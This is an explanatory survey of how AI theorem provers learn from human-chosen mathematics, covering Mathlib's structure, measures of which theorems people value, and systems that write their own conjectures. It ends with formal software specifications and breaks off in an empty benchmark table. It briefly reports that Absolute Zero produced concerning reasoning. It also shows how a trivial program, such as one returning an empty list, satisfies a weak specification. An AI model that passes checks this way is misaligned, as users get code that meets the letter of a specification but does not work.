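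Li and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on a February 2026 version of the library to see which subjects it covers. They gave the algorithm data on which declarations use which others, but no information about their subjects. It found seven large groups, which the researchers could easily label.

| Group | Declarations | Share of library |
|---|---|---|
| Order, sets and limits | 63,763 | 21% |
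| Category theory | 59,724 | 19% |
| Algebra | 54,649 | 18% |
| Combinatorics and discrete mathematics | 49,739 | 16% |
| Number theory and polynomials | 38,245 | 12% |
| Analysis and probability | 37,368 | 12% |
| Logic and set theory | 2,773 | 1% |

A learner could therefore use the links between theorems to recover the main subjects that people study, without any labels. The details would be less reliable, because the groups found from these links match the library's own folders with a score of only 0.34 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

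A subject's share of Mathlib is a poor guide to how much people care about it. Category theory, the abstract study of structures and the maps between them, takes up a fifth of the library, which is probably far more than its share of mathematical research. One reason is that other fields need it. Category theory and algebraic geometry have 38,042 links between them, more than any other two areas in Mathlib. Number theory makes up about 12% of Mathlib but 62% of the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, the repository of open problems. Both collections are written in Lean, but a model trained only on Mathlib would form a very different picture of mathematicians' interests from one trained only on *Formal Conjectures*.

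### How names shorten a theorem

In March 2026, a group of researchers proposed that what distinguishes the mathematics people value is how well definitions and lemmas compress it. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression Is All You Need*, tested the idea on 463,661 elements of Mathlib, using three measurements. One of their own examples, in slightly different notation, is a lemma saying that if p and q are both true, then q is true:

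```
theorem keep_right (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q :=
  fun h => And.right h
```

The *wrapped length* is the number of tokens in the source code, here about 20. The *unwrapped length* is the number of symbols left after repeatedly replacing every name with its definition or proof until only symbols built into Lean remain. In Lean's internal form, this lemma refers to `Sort` (the built-in symbol for types) four times, `And` twice and `And.right` once. All three are built in, so the unwrapped length is 7. The *depth* is the largest number of replacement steps needed to reach built-in symbols, here 1.

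For an element u that refers wᵢ times to each element vᵢ, the unwrapped length U satisfies

U(u) = Σ wᵢ U(vᵢ).

Suppose a second lemma refers to `keep_right` twice and to nothing else. Its unwrapped length is 14 and its depth is 2. A third lemma that refers twice to the second has length 28 and depth 3. Each lemma in this chain is equally short to write, but the hundredth would have an unwrapped length of about 4 × 10³⁰.

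Mathlib behaves much like this chain. The median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level of depth, while the median wrapped length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens down to a depth of around 300. The longest element, a theorem in algebraic geometry, would take about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols to write out in full. Even the trivial statement that zero is infinitesimal, in a number system that includes infinitely small numbers, has a wrapped length of 8 and an unwrapped length of 3.6 × 10³¹.

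To interpret the pattern, Aksenov and colleagues compared it with two simple mathematical models. In one, only the number of symbols matters, as with tally marks, so a few names can greatly shorten what one writes. With names for 1, 10, 100 and so on up to a million, any number below ten million takes at most 63 symbols, nine of each kind. In the other model, order matters, as with strings of letters. There are so many strings that a modest set of abbreviations always leaves some it can shorten by only a constant factor. Mathlib's growth curves look more like the first model. The researchers conclude that human mathematics is a thin, compressible part of formal mathematics, by which they mean everything that follows from the axioms. They suggest that the human part grows polynomially with the length of deduction allowed, while the whole grows exponentially.

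### Dull mathematics compresses too

The measurements cover only the compressible part of formal mathematics. Aksenov and colleagues did not sample theorems that people had passed over, so they had nothing to compare Mathlib with. They base their claim that most of formal mathematics resists compression on an argument about statements of the form "no choice of true and false values satisfies this formula". Anyone can produce such formulas in bulk. They argue that no system of definitions could radically shorten the proofs for typical ones, because that would contradict P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check have no fast method of solution. But short proofs alone would not contradict the conjecture; there would also have to be a fast way to find them.

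Even if the argument is right, it only separates human mathematics from random logic puzzles, which is easier than separating a theorem that people value from a boring one about the same objects. Nobody would want to read the invented chain of lemmas above, yet its wrapped length stays constant and its unwrapped length doubles at every level, just as in Mathlib. Any body of facts that people or programs organise into layers of short pieces would probably show the same curves.

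Lean's conventions also affect the numbers. When an author writes a + 0 = a, Lean silently adds references to its definitions of the plus sign and the numeral. Li and colleagues found that Lean inserts 74.2% of the links between declarations this way. These links count towards unwrapped length and depth. With a different extraction method and a slightly newer version of the library, Li and colleagues found 84 layers instead of about 300. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that Lean's type theory and its contributors' choices partly shape the data.

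They also propose using compression to measure how interesting a theorem is. One measure is the length of a theorem's proof divided by the length of its statement, which is high for a result like Fermat's Last Theorem. But they give a counterexample. For a suitably enormous number k that is easy to describe, the theorem "this system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols" has a short statement and a gigantic proof. There is one such theorem for every k, and few people would care about any particular one. They left open whether such measures agree with human judgement.

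### Three ways people single out a theorem

Gangloff took up that question in November 2026. Gangloff fitted a measure of interest to mathematicians' choices, whereas some programs that generate conjectures learn one from their own exploration. Mathlib records these choices in three places, and Gangloff used each to give every hand-written theorem a yes-or-no label.

Contributors usually begin a file with documentation, which may list the file's main results. These lists gave 3,205 theorems. Another 414 appear on four lists that the community keeps alongside the library, including a well-known list of 100 theorems for comparing proof assistants and a list of topics from an undergraduate curriculum. A further 1,684 theorems have a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem", in the comment attached to them. The three sets hardly overlap.

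Gangloff then described each theorem by a set of features. Some concern the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses, and how surprising its wording is to a language model. Others concern the proof, such as its length relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results below it, and how many subfields those results come from. A third group measures how much later theorems use the result. Gangloff replaced each measurement by its percentile within the theorem's subfield, so that algebra's proofs compete only with algebra's proofs. The model for a label c is

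P(c selects x) = σ(b + Σ wₖ φₖ(x)),

where φₖ(x) is the theorem's percentile on feature k, wₖ is how much weight that feature gets, b reflects how rarely anyone selects anything, and σ is the same S-shaped function that turns scores into probabilities in a reward model.

The test score is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random selected theorem above a random unselected one from the same subfield. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

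| What the ranking uses | Main results | Lists | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Features of the statement alone | 0.674 | 0.800 | 0.793 |
| Features of the proof alone | 0.756 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Statement and proof features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
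| A language model's rating of the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and rating together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The second row is close to what Aksenov and colleagues call depth, so their idea captures something people value. But on its own, it does worse than the full set of features on every label.

A score of 0.783 still allows many errors because main results are so rare. In a subfield with 10,000 unselected theorems, about 2,200 of them would rank above the average main result. The model can be used to roughly narrow down which theorems a mathematician would select, but not to identify them exactly.

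Part of the score also comes from outside the library, because one of the statement features is how well Qwen3, a general language model trained on a great deal of human writing, predicts the text. Ranking theorems from most to least predictable would place a listed or named theorem above an unselected one about 70% of the time. A prover trained from scratch on formal statements would lack that exposure to human writing. Predictability alone doesn't help identify main results, for which most of the signal is in the proofs. A prover that writes its own proofs could measure their length and depth, but its proofs may differ a lot from the human ones that Gangloff measured.

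### How widely the taste is shared

The three labels come from different practices, but similar features predict all of them. Gangloff fitted one set of weights to all three and measured how much of each label's above-chance score it kept. For main results, the shared weights alone score 0.758, so they keep (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. They keep 99% for the lists and 98% for the names. The shared weights give higher scores to theorems with a long proof relative to the statement, a deep chain of earlier results drawn from several subfields, and hypotheses written out explicitly.

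Weights fitted separately to each subfield, such as algebra or probability, predicted that subfield's selections no better than pooled weights did, and for main results they did clearly worse. That doesn't prove that the subfields have the same taste, since each separate model had less data to learn from. In research papers, authors do show personal preferences, but these are small next to what they share. Gangloff looked at which results 500 prolific authors chose to state in their introductions, and fitted each author's deviation from the common weights twice, once on each half of the author's papers. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field.

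Mathlib's labels all come from one community, which reviews its documentation and uses automatic checkers to enforce common standards. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes these checkers, called linters, as a way to tell contributors about common pitfalls without using up maintainers' time. To find out whether the agreement was just house style, Gangloff applied Mathlib's weights to two older libraries, Metamath's and HOL Light's, which have their own communities and logics. Only five features were available in all three libraries, none of them from a language model.

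| Selected theorems | Mathlib's weights | The library's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath, list of 100 theorems | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| Metamath, named after a person | 0.672 | 0.654 |
| Metamath, other names | 0.416 | 0.583 |
| HOL Light, list of 100 theorems | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| HOL Light, named after a person | 0.749 | 0.715 |
| HOL Light, other names | 0.536 | 0.741 |

Mathlib's weights work well for famous theorems, although some of the sets tested are tiny (HOL Light's has only 27 theorems in the part of the library tested). They fail for other named results. In Metamath, most of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, and Mathlib's weights rank them below ordinary theorems. People evidently name some results because they admire them and others because they often need to refer to them, and one set of weights can't identify both kinds.

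### Heavily used theorems

When Gangloff added later use to the other features, the scores changed by at most 0.003. This suggests that later use adds little as a measure of importance, though it would be a convenient one because a learner can count links without understanding anything.

In Li and colleagues' network analysis of Mathlib, the most heavily used declaration is `OfNat.ofNat`, which gives numerals like 0 and 1 their meaning and has 89,936 uses. The second is the fact that everything equals itself. The Chinese remainder theorem, which students have learned for generations, isn't in the top 100. About 44.8% of the theorems (109,088) are not used by any other declaration. Some of these are automatically generated copies of other theorems, restated for addition, and others are the final results that a whole file leads up to.

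Lean also lets authors call a result either a `theorem` or a `lemma`, and mathematicians usually reserve `theorem` for more important results. The kernel treats the two identically. Li and colleagues recovered the labels from the source code and found that other declarations use a `theorem` 5.16 times on average and a `lemma` 3.52 times. The label is a noisy indicator of importance. For example, the principle that two functions with the same values are equal is labelled a lemma and has 15,574 uses, while 48,177 results labelled as theorems have none.

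Definitions are different, because people seem to value them for what they make possible. Of 43,306 hand-written definitions, 2,735 appear in their file's documentation as main definitions. Features of a definition's text predict which ones with an AUROC of only 0.609, while later use predicts them with an AUROC of 0.677. Gangloff also tried to predict from a definition's form whether people would go on to use it heavily, but form added nothing once the model included existing use. A learner could therefore tell from use which concepts mathematicians rely on, but it would struggle to judge a new one.

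### The theorem and its dull neighbours

So far the model has compared theorems that can differ in every way, but a person who poses a problem often has to choose between versions of almost the same statement. For example, every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. A special case covers only even numbers. A weaker version is that every whole number above 1 has a factor above 1. A more general version covers every whole number except 1, including 0, which every prime divides. A prover could prove any of these. A textbook would normally give the original, but someone building a library might prefer the general version because it applies to more cases.

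Gangloff built a test from choices like this. A language model wrote "dull" variants of theorems that mathematicians had singled out: special cases, weaker versions, generalizations and trivial rewordings. Lean checked that each variant made sense, and an automated prover had to prove it. This produced 1,467 groups, typically of six candidates, and in each group the model had to find the statement that people had kept.

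With all its features, the model found the right statement in 55% of groups, against 21% for random choice. Most of that gain came from one feature, which measures how surprising a statement is given the text before it in its file. Gangloff treats this as a leak, because authors write that text to lead up to the theorem they have in mind, and someone choosing a new theorem has no such text. Without that feature, the model found the right statement in 33% of groups. A language model asked to rate the candidates did so in 34%.

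Even the remaining advantage over chance seems to have little to do with taste. Gangloff removed the features that count a statement's arguments, refitted the weights with one type of variant left out, and tested them on that type. The refitted model ranked the real theorem above weaker versions 55% of the time and above generalizations 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It ranked the real theorem above special cases only 16% of the time. The weights reflected how the language model tends to write each type of variant, which did not carry over to the type left out.

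The results get worse as the alternatives become more similar to the main result. The model ranks a main result above a random theorem from the same subfield 78% of the time. When the alternative is an ordinary lemma from the same file, a version of the model that still uses the preceding text ranks the main result higher about 60% of the time. For close variants, the model has almost no information to use. A more powerful learner might do better, since Gangloff's model only adds up a few hand-picked features. But the language model did hardly any better on the variants, even though it was trained on far more mathematics than any prover trained from scratch.

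This last test is the most relevant to a prover. Gangloff's labels come from documentation, comments and separate lists, which a prover may not be given. Without them, it has only the statements that people kept, and no similar true statements that people left out to compare them with.

None of these studies measured goals. Gangloff's labels record which theorems people selected but not why, and Gangloff notes that those people did not include applied mathematicians or scientists who use mathematics. A theorem about `variance X P` looks the same whether an insurer wants it to set premiums or a casino owner wants it to keep an advantage over the players.

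## Letting machines write the questions

If human statements carry information about the people who posed them, developers could try to keep that information out by having a machine write the statements. Several groups have built conjecturers, which are programs or models that write new statements for a prover, but they did so for a different reason. People have formalized few problems, and a prover learns little from problems it always or never solves. Some conjecturers start from one human problem, and others start from only a list of axioms.

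### Variants of one problem

AlphaProof uses machine-written statements when its ordinary search can't solve a problem. Hubert and colleagues collected 791 examples for Gemini, each pairing a Lean problem with a variant of it. The examples illustrate familiar ways of approaching a hard problem, such as simplifying it, generalizing it or looking for an analogous one. Gemini then writes variants of the target problem, and a separate program makes more by systematically changing its assumptions or its conclusion. Promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembles the target's, become starting points for more variants, in up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of distinct statements for each target.

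A copy of AlphaProof's network then trains on the target problem and its variants, as in the main training. With 12 TPU-hours of search per problem and no variants, AlphaProof solved 43.7% of a set of 258 past Olympiad problems and 39.4% of a set of Putnam problems. Training on variants, at 500 TPU-days per problem, raised these figures to 58.3% and 56.1%. Some of the gain may come from using a thousand times as much computing, since running the ordinary search 360 times as long had already added more than ten percentage points on each set.

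People still chose the target and the 791 pairs, and Gemini had learned from human text. The variants add no information about whoever posed the target to what these sources already contain. Nobody wants the variants for their own sake, and AlphaProof stops working on them as soon as it proves the target.

### A conjecturer trained on a library

In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained a single language model to both write conjectures and prove them. To write a conjecture, the model receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma used in the proof, and produces a new, related statement. It first learns to do this from libraries of human proofs. In each training example, it sees a lemma and a theorem whose proof uses that lemma, and has to write a later theorem from the same file whose proof also uses it.

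This step teaches the model about human taste more directly than anything in AlphaProof's training on Lean, because the conjecturer is trained to predict what a human author chose to state next. Proving a theorem doesn't require knowing why anyone stated it. STP uses one model for both conjecturing and proving, so whatever the conjecturer learns is stored in the prover's weights.

In the main loop, the prover divides its attempts equally between new conjectures and human problems that it hasn't yet proved. For the Lean experiments, most of the human problems came from LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements translated from ordinary language. The conjecturer then trains on its own barely provable conjectures, those that the prover proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. The proof must also use the lemma that the conjecturer started from.

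A further filter removes the 20% of remaining conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to their statements. Dong and Ma added it to discourage artificially complicated statements. Gangloff found that Mathlib's main results tend to have a higher ratio of proof length to statement length, so the filter probably favours statements slightly closer to human taste.

After about 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The best earlier result, from a system that trained without a conjecturer, was about 13%. An experiment with another proof assistant, Isabelle, suggests why the conjectures helped. At one point, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved human problems succeeded, which left the model with almost nothing to learn from. It proved at least 47% of its own conjectures.

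### Collapse onto a few topics

Rewarding each conjecture separately can narrow the range of topics. Suppose a conjecturer is rewarded for statements that are barely provable, and 30% of its algebra statements qualify, compared with 20% of its number theory statements. It starts by writing equal numbers of both, and in each later round it copies the mix of its rewarded statements from the round before. If the success rates stay the same, algebra makes up 60% of its output after one round and 98% after ten. This happens because the conjecturer judges difficulty slightly better in algebra, regardless of how much anyone cares about the subject.

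Dong and Ma tried to prevent this by weighting the selected conjectures so that, as a whole, they resembled the human-written problems that the prover had not yet proved. Human choices of topic therefore affect STP in two ways, through the theorems that the conjecturer starts from and through this correction.

The correction may not have been enough. Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) report in *LeanConjecturer* that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on particular topics even when the starting theorems are diverse, but they give no measurements.

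Their own system uses OpenAI's o3 model to write conjectures instead of training a model to do it. They gave o3 the contents of 40 Mathlib files and asked for theorems similar, but not identical, to those in each file. The system fed the new statements back to the model for up to 15 rounds. Of 12,289 conjectures, 10,950 were valid Lean and 4,130 of those were new. A standard automatic tactic couldn't prove 3,776 of the new ones. Some of these may be false, since the tactic fails on false statements as well as hard ones.

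Onda and colleagues then trained an existing prover on conjectures from a single file about topology, and found that it got better at that kind of problem. The choice of file determined the topic. The number of conjectures is a poor measure of human interest, since one Mathlib file with a single theorem yielded 412.

### No human problems, but human text

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed human-written problems from this stage of training, but they started with a language model already trained on human text. Their system sets itself puzzles about short Python programs. It works out a program's output from its input, finds an input that gives a certain output, or writes a program that fits several examples. Running the code shows whether an answer is right, as a proof checker does in mathematics. The only example people supplied was a program that returns its input,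 and Zhao and colleagues say the system could have started without it.

If the model solves a puzzle in a share s of its attempts, it earns a reward for having posed the puzzle:

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 otherwise.

A puzzle the model solves once in eight attempts scores 0.875, and one it solves seven times in eight scores 0.125. The rule is similar to STP's and depends only on what the model can currently do.

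The puzzles still reflect people, because the model learned from human code what programs normally look like. The model may also retain other things it learned from people. When Zhao and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B, the model occasionally produced reasoning they found concerning, and they called for work on safety training for such systems.

### Starting from axioms

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, learned from theorems that no person had chosen. A program generated random geometric premises, and a solver deduced what followed from them. For example, given a triangle and the midpoints of two of its sides, the solver could deduce that the line through the midpoints is parallel to the third side. Each deduction gave the system a theorem and a proof to learn from.

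Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* that AlphaGeometry trained on hundreds of millions of such problems and was highly effective on Olympiad geometry. People had still decided which geometric objects the premises could contain and which rules the solver could use. Olympiad problems use the same objects and rules, so some of the random theorems were bound to resemble them. The method is harder to apply to other subjects because each needs its own solver.

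Poesia and colleagues' system, Minimo, needs no such solver, and its network starts with random weights. Minimo receives the axioms of one subject (logic, arithmetic or group theory) and no human text, proofs or problems. Its program lists the symbols that could come next in a well-formed statement, and the network chooses among them, so even an untrained network writes well-formed statements instead of nonsense. The network also chooses proof steps from a list.

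At first the network proves only 10–20% of its conjectures, so Minimo also learns from failed attempts. Suppose it conjectures 2 + 1 = 0. The search can't prove this, but along the way it may prove 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo then treats 2 + 1 = 3 as though it had been the goal and trains on that proof.

The conjecturer learns to aim for hard but provable statements. After each round, Minimo ranks the proofs it has found by how likely the current network was to produce them. It labels a statement "hard" if its proof is among the least likely 10% and "trivial" if its proof is among the most likely 50%. The network learns to write statements that match a given label, and what counts as hard changes as the prover improves.

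Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds of 200 conjectures in each subject. In group theory, the average proof grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 steps to 9. The nine-step proof was of this statement, in which e is the identity element (the group's equivalent of 1 in multiplication):

for every g, if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Multiplying by e changes nothing, so the statement is a complicated way of writing something simple. Unlike Mathlib's contributors, Minimo couldn't add definitions or proved lemmas to its library, so it mostly made its conjectures harder by making them longer.

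Even so, Minimo got better at human problems. Poesia and colleagues tested it on 35 theorems from a 1952 logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches people Lean, and its success rate rose steadily on both sets. The theorems were elementary, and Minimo could reasonably be expected to prove them without lemmas, so the results don't show that it could learn research mathematics.

Minimo comes close to a system whose only human input is a page or two of axioms and settings. The axioms still show something about people's interests, since mathematicians study groups much more than most other structures they could define. But the axioms contain hardly any information about which theorems people find worth stating, and none about what people want a theorem for.

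### Listing every question

People can also generate questions without a neural network by writing a rule that lists every question of a certain kind. The Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao started in 2024, did this for equations about a single operation, written ∘, that combines two things into one, such as the commutative law, x ∘ y = y ∘ x. The rule lists every equation that uses the operation at most four times, and counts two equations as one if they differ only in variable names or in which side is written first.

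There are 4,694 such laws. The project's goal was to determine, for each law, which of the others follow from it, a total of 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications. A prover could train on these questions, though the project itself wasn't a training run.

The rule fixes all 22 million questions, so they can't carry more information about people than the rule does. If the organisers had picked it from 1,024 equally likely rules, their choice would carry at most 10 bits. Four operations is the smallest limit that includes the associative law, x ∘ (y ∘ z) = (x ∘ y) ∘ z, which mathematicians use constantly. But a learner that saw only the list couldn't tell that this law matters more to people than the other 4,693. It could learn which implications interest people only if people picked them out, which would be a new human choice.

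### When self-made questions lead to progress

A system that poses its own questions could get stuck on them. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives mathematical conditions under which such a system keeps improving. It represents all theorems as points in a network. Two theorems can be neighbours only if every prover of the type under study has a similar chance of proving each. In the simplest version, the conjecturer takes a theorem with a known proof and moves to one of its neighbours at random.

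Suppose a prover can prove a theorem at least 50% of the time, and its success rates on neighbouring theorems differ by at most 25 percentage points. It can then prove any neighbour of that theorem at least 25% of the time, so a few attempts will usually produce a proof to train on. After training, the prover succeeds on the neighbour at least 50% of the time too, and the conjecturer can move on to that neighbour's own neighbours.

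Chen and Li show that the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially if the following conditions hold.

- The system starts with some theorems whose proofs it knows, such as school exercises.
- After training on a sample of theorems, the prover succeeds reliably on all but a small share ε of others drawn from the same source.
- Neighbours have similar success rates, and the conjecturer can find them.
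- The graph is infinite and well connected, so that for any finite set of theorems, at least a share 1/κ of the set's connections lead outside it.
- The share ε is less than 1/(2κ²).

After t rounds, the number of theorems the prover can prove is at least a constant times

[(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t).

If at least half of the connections always lead outside, then κ = 2, and the theorem guarantees growth only when ε is below 12.5%. With ε = 5%, the guaranteed minimum grows by about 18% per round and doubles roughly every four rounds. With ε = 15%, the theorem does not guarantee growth.

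The count may consist mostly of near-duplicates, such as longer and longer sums, so Chen and Li also measure diversity by counting how many theorems lie within a few steps of something the prover can already prove. Suppose there are five groups of 1,000 theorems, and each theorem is connected to every other theorem in its group and to one theorem in each other group. A conjecturer that picks neighbours at random leaves its group on 0.4% of steps. Chen and Li's improved version favours neighbours that lead to different parts of the graph, and leaves its group on about 80% of steps.

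A method like this might prevent topic collapse without using human problems as a guide, though Chen and Li offer proofs but no experiments. Their measure of diversity also doesn't account for what people care about, so a conjecturer that explored the graph evenly could spend most of its time in areas that no mathematician would find interesting.

### Learning what is interesting

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to get a machine to discover which concepts are worth pursuing. Their system builds new definitions from old ones by fixed rules. Starting from multiplication, one rule produces "x divides y", another counts a number's divisors, and a third picks out the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. The same rules could just as easily produce the numbers with exactly seven divisors.

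A short program scores how interesting each concept is, and the system uses these scores to choose what to develop next. A language model writes many such programs and improves on those that work best. The resulting programs led to more discoveries in elementary number theory and finite fields than scoring rules written by hand.

This measure depends partly on human choices, although Gangloff describes it as learned from the system's own exploration, independently of what humans select. The system doesn't follow human choices while it explores, but Tsoukalas and colleagues judge each scoring program by how many concepts it finds from a fixed list of well-known ones. If primes are on the list and numbers with seven divisors aren't, a program that leads to primes scores better. The search therefore favours measures that agree with past human choices, and the language model that writes the programs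 was trained on text about many of the same concepts.

### What human questions add to performance

Zhao and colleagues provide the most useful comparison between human-written and machine-written questions, because three of the systems they tested started from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives average scores on coding and mathematics tests.

| Questions used in training | Coding | Mathematics |
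|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 52.0 | 27.5 |
| About 8,500 curated mathematics problems | 54.0 | 38.5 |
| About 57,000 curated mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 |
| Coding puzzles that the model set itself | 55.2 | 38.4 |

Training on its own puzzles raised the model's mathematics score as much as training on 8,500 curated problems did, and about three points less than training on 57,000. This is a good result for puzzles about computer programs, although the training methods also differed in other ways. A version that started from a model specialized in coding had the best overall average of the models Zhao and colleagues compared, but its mathematics score, 39.1, was lower than those of three of the four models trained on curated mathematics problems.

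STP shows that adding machine-written questions to human-written ones helps, but it doesn't show what would happen without the human-written ones. Dong and Ma report that its final model solved 65.0% of MiniF2F with 3,200 attempts per problem. AlphaProof, which trained mainly on translations of human-written problems, has since solved nearly all of a corrected version of that benchmark, but used far more computing power.

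Dropping human questions therefore seems to do little harm when the model has already read a great deal of human text, or when the subject is as narrow as Olympiad geometry. But that text probably conveys much more about people than the questions would have. Minimo uses neither human text nor human questions, but it has only proved elementary theorems. It is unclear how much of this weakness comes from the lack of human questions, because Minimo also ran for only five rounds and couldn't reuse lemmas.

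### Human tests as a source of information

The developers of all these training systems tested them on problems or theorems that people had chosen. Similarly, *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a system that writes and proves its own conjectures, and shows it rediscovering a theorem from mathematical research.

A test score affects a network's final weights only if someone acts on it. Suppose a developer trains eight versions of a prover on machine-written statements and keeps the one that does best on MiniF2F. The choice depends on which problems people put into MiniF2F, so the chosen weights may contain information about those people that the training statements didn't.

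The amount is limited. Choosing one of N versions adds at most log₂ N bits, which is 3 bits for eight versions. If a developer makes k such choices in a row, the earlier bound on what the weights can reveal about people's purposes becomes

I(G;W) ≤ I(G;S) + k log₂ N,

where G stands for the purposes, S for the training statements and W for the final weights. A hundred choices among eight versions could add up to 300 bits. Most of these would probably concern which version is better at mathematics in general, and only a few would be about people. But a few bits are enough to favour a conjecturer that writes competition-style algebra over one that writes topology, and that preference would then affect millions of training statements.

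Developers also select each other's systems this way. When Onda and colleagues needed a prover for their conjectures, they used DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and cited its high score on MiniF2F. Other groups copy and extend the methods that do well on human-written problems, so human interests can influence a system even if its own developers never used such problems to choose between versions.

A developer who wanted to keep this information out could use only machine-made tests to choose between versions of the model, and try human problems once at the end. But it is hard to find a machine-made test that tracks anything people value. For example, Minimo was improving, as measured by the length of its proofs, when it produced the nine-step theorem about multiplying by e.

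## Specifications for software and other systems

A formal specification states what a program must do. It is more likely than a theorem to record a practical goal, because people ask for a program in order to use it, while they usually ask for a proof to find out whether a theorem is true. But a program that satisfies its specification can still be useless.

### Sorting a list

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes down conditions that the program must meet. The verifier breaks them into small logical claims, called proof obligations, and an automatic solver tries to prove each one. A first attempt at specifying a sorting program in Dafny might look like this:

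```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

The program takes a list `a` of whole numbers and returns a list `b`. The `ensures` line requires that no number in `b` be larger than a later one. The one-line program `b := [];` always returns an empty list, and it passes because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order.

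Requiring `b` to be as long as `a` doesn't solve the problem, since the program could return the right number of zeros. Requiring the two lists to contain the same numbers as well still lets 2, 2, 5 become 2, 5, 5. The condition that works is

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records which numbers a list contains and how often each occurs, so `b` must now be a rearrangement of `a`. Every list of whole numbers has exactly one ordered rearrangement, so the two conditions together determine the output.

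A sorting specification that describes only the output doesn't determine how a program produces it. To sort a million numbers, a program that compares every pair makes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good method needs about 20 million. Both satisfy the specification, as does a program that uses far more memory than it needs.

If the items are patients sorted by urgency, the two conditions don't fully determine the output either. A stable sort keeps equally urgent patients in order of arrival, which most people in a waiting room would consider fair, but neither condition requires it. Nothing in the specification indicates why anyone wants the list sorted.

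Experts miss gaps like the one in the first attempt. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so the empty list satisfied it. An automatic check found the gap by altering the correct answers to test cases and seeing whether the specification rejected them.

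Such checks need correct answers to start from, and Lahiri argues that only the user can say what counts as correct. Someone who asks a program to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may want 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. The tool TiCoder looks for inputs on which candidate programs produce different outputs and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The user can answer yes, no or undefined, so each answer gives at most about 1.6 bits of information about what the user wants.

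### Rules about people

Specifications for systems that affect people can mention needs and harms directly. Suppose a hospital requires that a pump never give a patient more than 60 milligrams of a painkiller per kilogram of body weight in 24 hours. The rule refers to a patient and a dose, and it exists because too much of the drug is dangerous. The limit also reflects how much risk somebody accepted in return for pain relief, and a more cautious hospital might have set it at 40 milligrams.

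Suppose a specification says that staff may open a patient's record only if they are treating that patient or there is an emergency. The rule reflects a wish for privacy, and the emergency exception shows that somebody ranked saving a life above privacy.

Both rules have the same weakness as the first sorting specification. A pump that never delivers painkiller obeys the dosing limit, and a system that locks everyone out obeys the access rule. The hospital would have to add that the pump gives a prescribed dose when it is safe, and that a treating doctor can always open the record.

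The verifier ignores the meaning of names, so a programmer could replace "patient" with `T1` and "weight" with `f2` throughout and every proof would still pass. Only a learner that has already read about overdoses, as a language model has, can tell from the names who could be hurt and how.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which a verified system can fail people. In the requirement gap, the stated requirements differ from what people want. For example, a hospital specifying a painkiller pump might forget to require that it deliver any painkiller at all. In the model gap, the formal description differs from the world. The pump uses a patient weight that somebody typed in, and if the scales were wrong, the patient may get an overdose even though the proof is valid. The paper argues that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either gap is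 closed.

### Benchmarks for verified code

Three benchmarks from 2025 show how people write specifications for programs and how well AI systems meet them.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 programming tasks in Lean, 108 translated from earlier Dafny collections and 81 adapted from students' coursework. At least two of the researchers reviewed each task, and they made sure that each specification accepted correct answers and rejected altered ones.

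Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote the Lean specifications in *CLEVER* by hand for 161 exercises from HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems. Each specification took an average of 25 minutes to write and 15 to review. They phrased the specifications so that a model couldn't simply copy them into a program. The one for adding x and y, for example, requires that the result minus x minus y equal 0. Someone who just wanted a sum wouldn't write it that way, so the wording reflects the researchers' wish to test models.

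Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, assembled 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. They drew on existing benchmarks and documentation, and used language models to translate many of the specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* has since used this collection as its main broad benchmark.

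| Benchmark | Code passes tests | Specification matches the reference | Proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
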